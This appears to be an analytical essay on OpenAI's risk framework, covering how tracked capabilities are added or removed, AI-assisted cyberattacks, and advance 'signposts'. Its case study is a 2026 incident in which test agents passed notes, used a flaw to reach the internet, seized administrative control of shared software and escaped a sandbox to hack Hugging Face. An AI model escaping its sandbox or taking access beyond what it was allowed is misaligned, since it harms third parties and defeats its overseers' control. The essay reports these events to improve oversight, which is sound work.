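The biggest gap was in planning for the test setting itself. OpenAI's framework tied most of its safeguards to releasing a model or using it widely inside the company, and its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover every research run. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software from its commercial products. OpenAI had built sandboxes for its tests, but it had thought of testing mainly as a way to measure a danger and had given much less thought to the possibility that the danger could start during a test.

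Others also overlooked the possibility that a developer's own test could cause an incident. Hugging Face wondered whether its attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open model, but did not mention a developer's test. Two US representatives cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, their bill would require developers to report incidents only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It would therefore not have required a report on this incident. The draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure.

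### Attacks that are cheaper but not new

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They had broken into some organisations' systems and made some services unavailable. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, but they could attack more quickly, persistently and cheaply than before.

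If a company required a danger to involve a new kind of attack, it would leave these attacks off its list. OpenAI's "net new" criterion does not exclude them, because it also covers old crimes that become much cheaper or larger in scale. The NCSC's description closely matches the risk that OpenAI attached to its "High" threshold for cybersecurity in 2025, a growing volume of existing kinds of attack. A novelty criterion should therefore specify that cost and scale count. The attacks would be more likely to fail the severity criterion, since a few intrusions and outages cause far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

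The best-known tests match these events less well than the lists do. Zero Energy and the browser tests measure whether a model can defeat a difficult target. The tools behind the recent attacks often look for systems reachable from the internet and try lists of weak passwords, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Suppose each attempt to break into an organisation costs a criminal $100 and works 2% of the time. A $10,000 budget pays for 100 attempts and produces two break-ins on average. If an AI tool cuts the cost of an attempt to $5 without changing the success rate, the same budget pays for 2,000 attempts and produces an average of 40 break-ins. Measuring only the success rate would miss this change, so evaluators also need to measure the cost of each successful attack.

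It is hard to tell how much frontier models contributed to the rise, because free tools for automated hacking appeared in the same year and the NCSC depends partly on victims to report attacks. Old weaknesses also explain much of the damage. Richard Horne, the centre's chief executive, said that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us", but had let attackers find long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale (ITPro, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*). Even so, today's cheap open models can do things that only frontier models could do a year or two ago, so testing frontier models for cheap, repetitive attacks would give defenders some warning.

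### Who changes a list, and on what evidence

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but a review doesn't have to lead to changes. The April 2025 revision was the first since December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company announced another revision in August 2026.

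OpenAI's procedure for updating its legal framework is more specific. It names the people who can propose an update, including the heads of preparedness and information security, and puts the legal department in charge. Each yearly assessment can take account of new laws, new model abilities and incidents at other companies. OpenAI must publish important changes and its reasons for them within 30 days. The EU's code also requires developers to look for risks beyond the four it specifies.

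OpenAI needs evidence that a capability meets all five of its criteria before adding it as a tracked category. It can remove a category by deciding that the capability doesn't meet them, as it did with persuasion. Removal should require at least as much evidence as addition, because a company that wrongly removes a capability may stop running the tests that would have exposed the mistake. If it wrongly adds one, the tests will keep coming back negative and somebody will eventually question the expense.

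New evidence often comes from incidents, so there is a danger that each revision will focus on the most recent one. In August 2026 OpenAI required stronger isolation for risky research work and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Both steps were sensible and addressed what had gone wrong in July. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company told reporters they were not only a response to the breach. Revisions should take account of incidents, but hacking produces frequent, visible failures, while some worse dangers may produce none until a catastrophe. A list that follows incidents will tend to become more detailed about hacking and neglect other dangers.

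Evaluators can use Davis's method of opening up a scenario to learn more from each incident. They can list the features that might have been different. The model could have been in training, in a test, in use by staff or in use by customers. It could have acted alone or with others, and with its safeguards on or off. These options give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases, including the July incident, and evaluators can check which of the other 15 nobody has examined.

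### The case for signposts agreed in advance

A signpost is an observation that people agree in advance will force a decision. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is an example. In 2025, the company wrote that it would halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. When early evidence suggested in August 2026 that Astra might reach the threshold, OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run of that type on hold. The incident also contributed to that decision, but the threshold gave OpenAI a standard it had written before it knew which product would be delayed.

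The same case shows how a planned revision can be delayed. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. In August 2026 it was still only promising an update, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that threshold.

For capabilities that nobody has listed, a signpost has to describe a kind of surprise. OpenAI's staff had several in the weeks before the attack:

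- In May, agents that couldn't get the files they needed began leaving one another notes. By 26 May some had used a flaw to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed unauthorised access.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test. They advised that it did not need to stop.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrative control of the shared software. They took it offline and blocked the flaws they had found, and hacking tests resumed two days later.

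The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno criticises OpenAI for fixing the immediate flaws and carrying on.

If OpenAI had agreed to pause similar work and review its threat models whenever there was unauthorised internet access from a sandbox, the rule would have applied by 26 May, six weeks before the agents escaped again on 8 July. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team only a little over a day before the break-in. The rule did not require hindsight, because OpenAI had identified escape from a sandbox as a danger in 2025.

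Nobody can write a signpost for something they haven't imagined, but a broader rule can cover some of these cases. Evaluators could, for example, agree to review their list whenever a model reaches its goal by a route that the test's designers thought was closed. This rule would have applied to the faulty router in Zero Energy. It would also produce false alarms, since models often find harmless shortcuts, so evaluators would need to do a short review before any expensive response.

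A company could also avoid reaching a signpost by not looking for it, or could move the signpost when a model gets close. Outside investigators with access to internal records can help with the first problem. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of incidents like this one. To address the second problem, a company can promise to publish any change to a signpost, with its reasons, before running the tests the change would affect.
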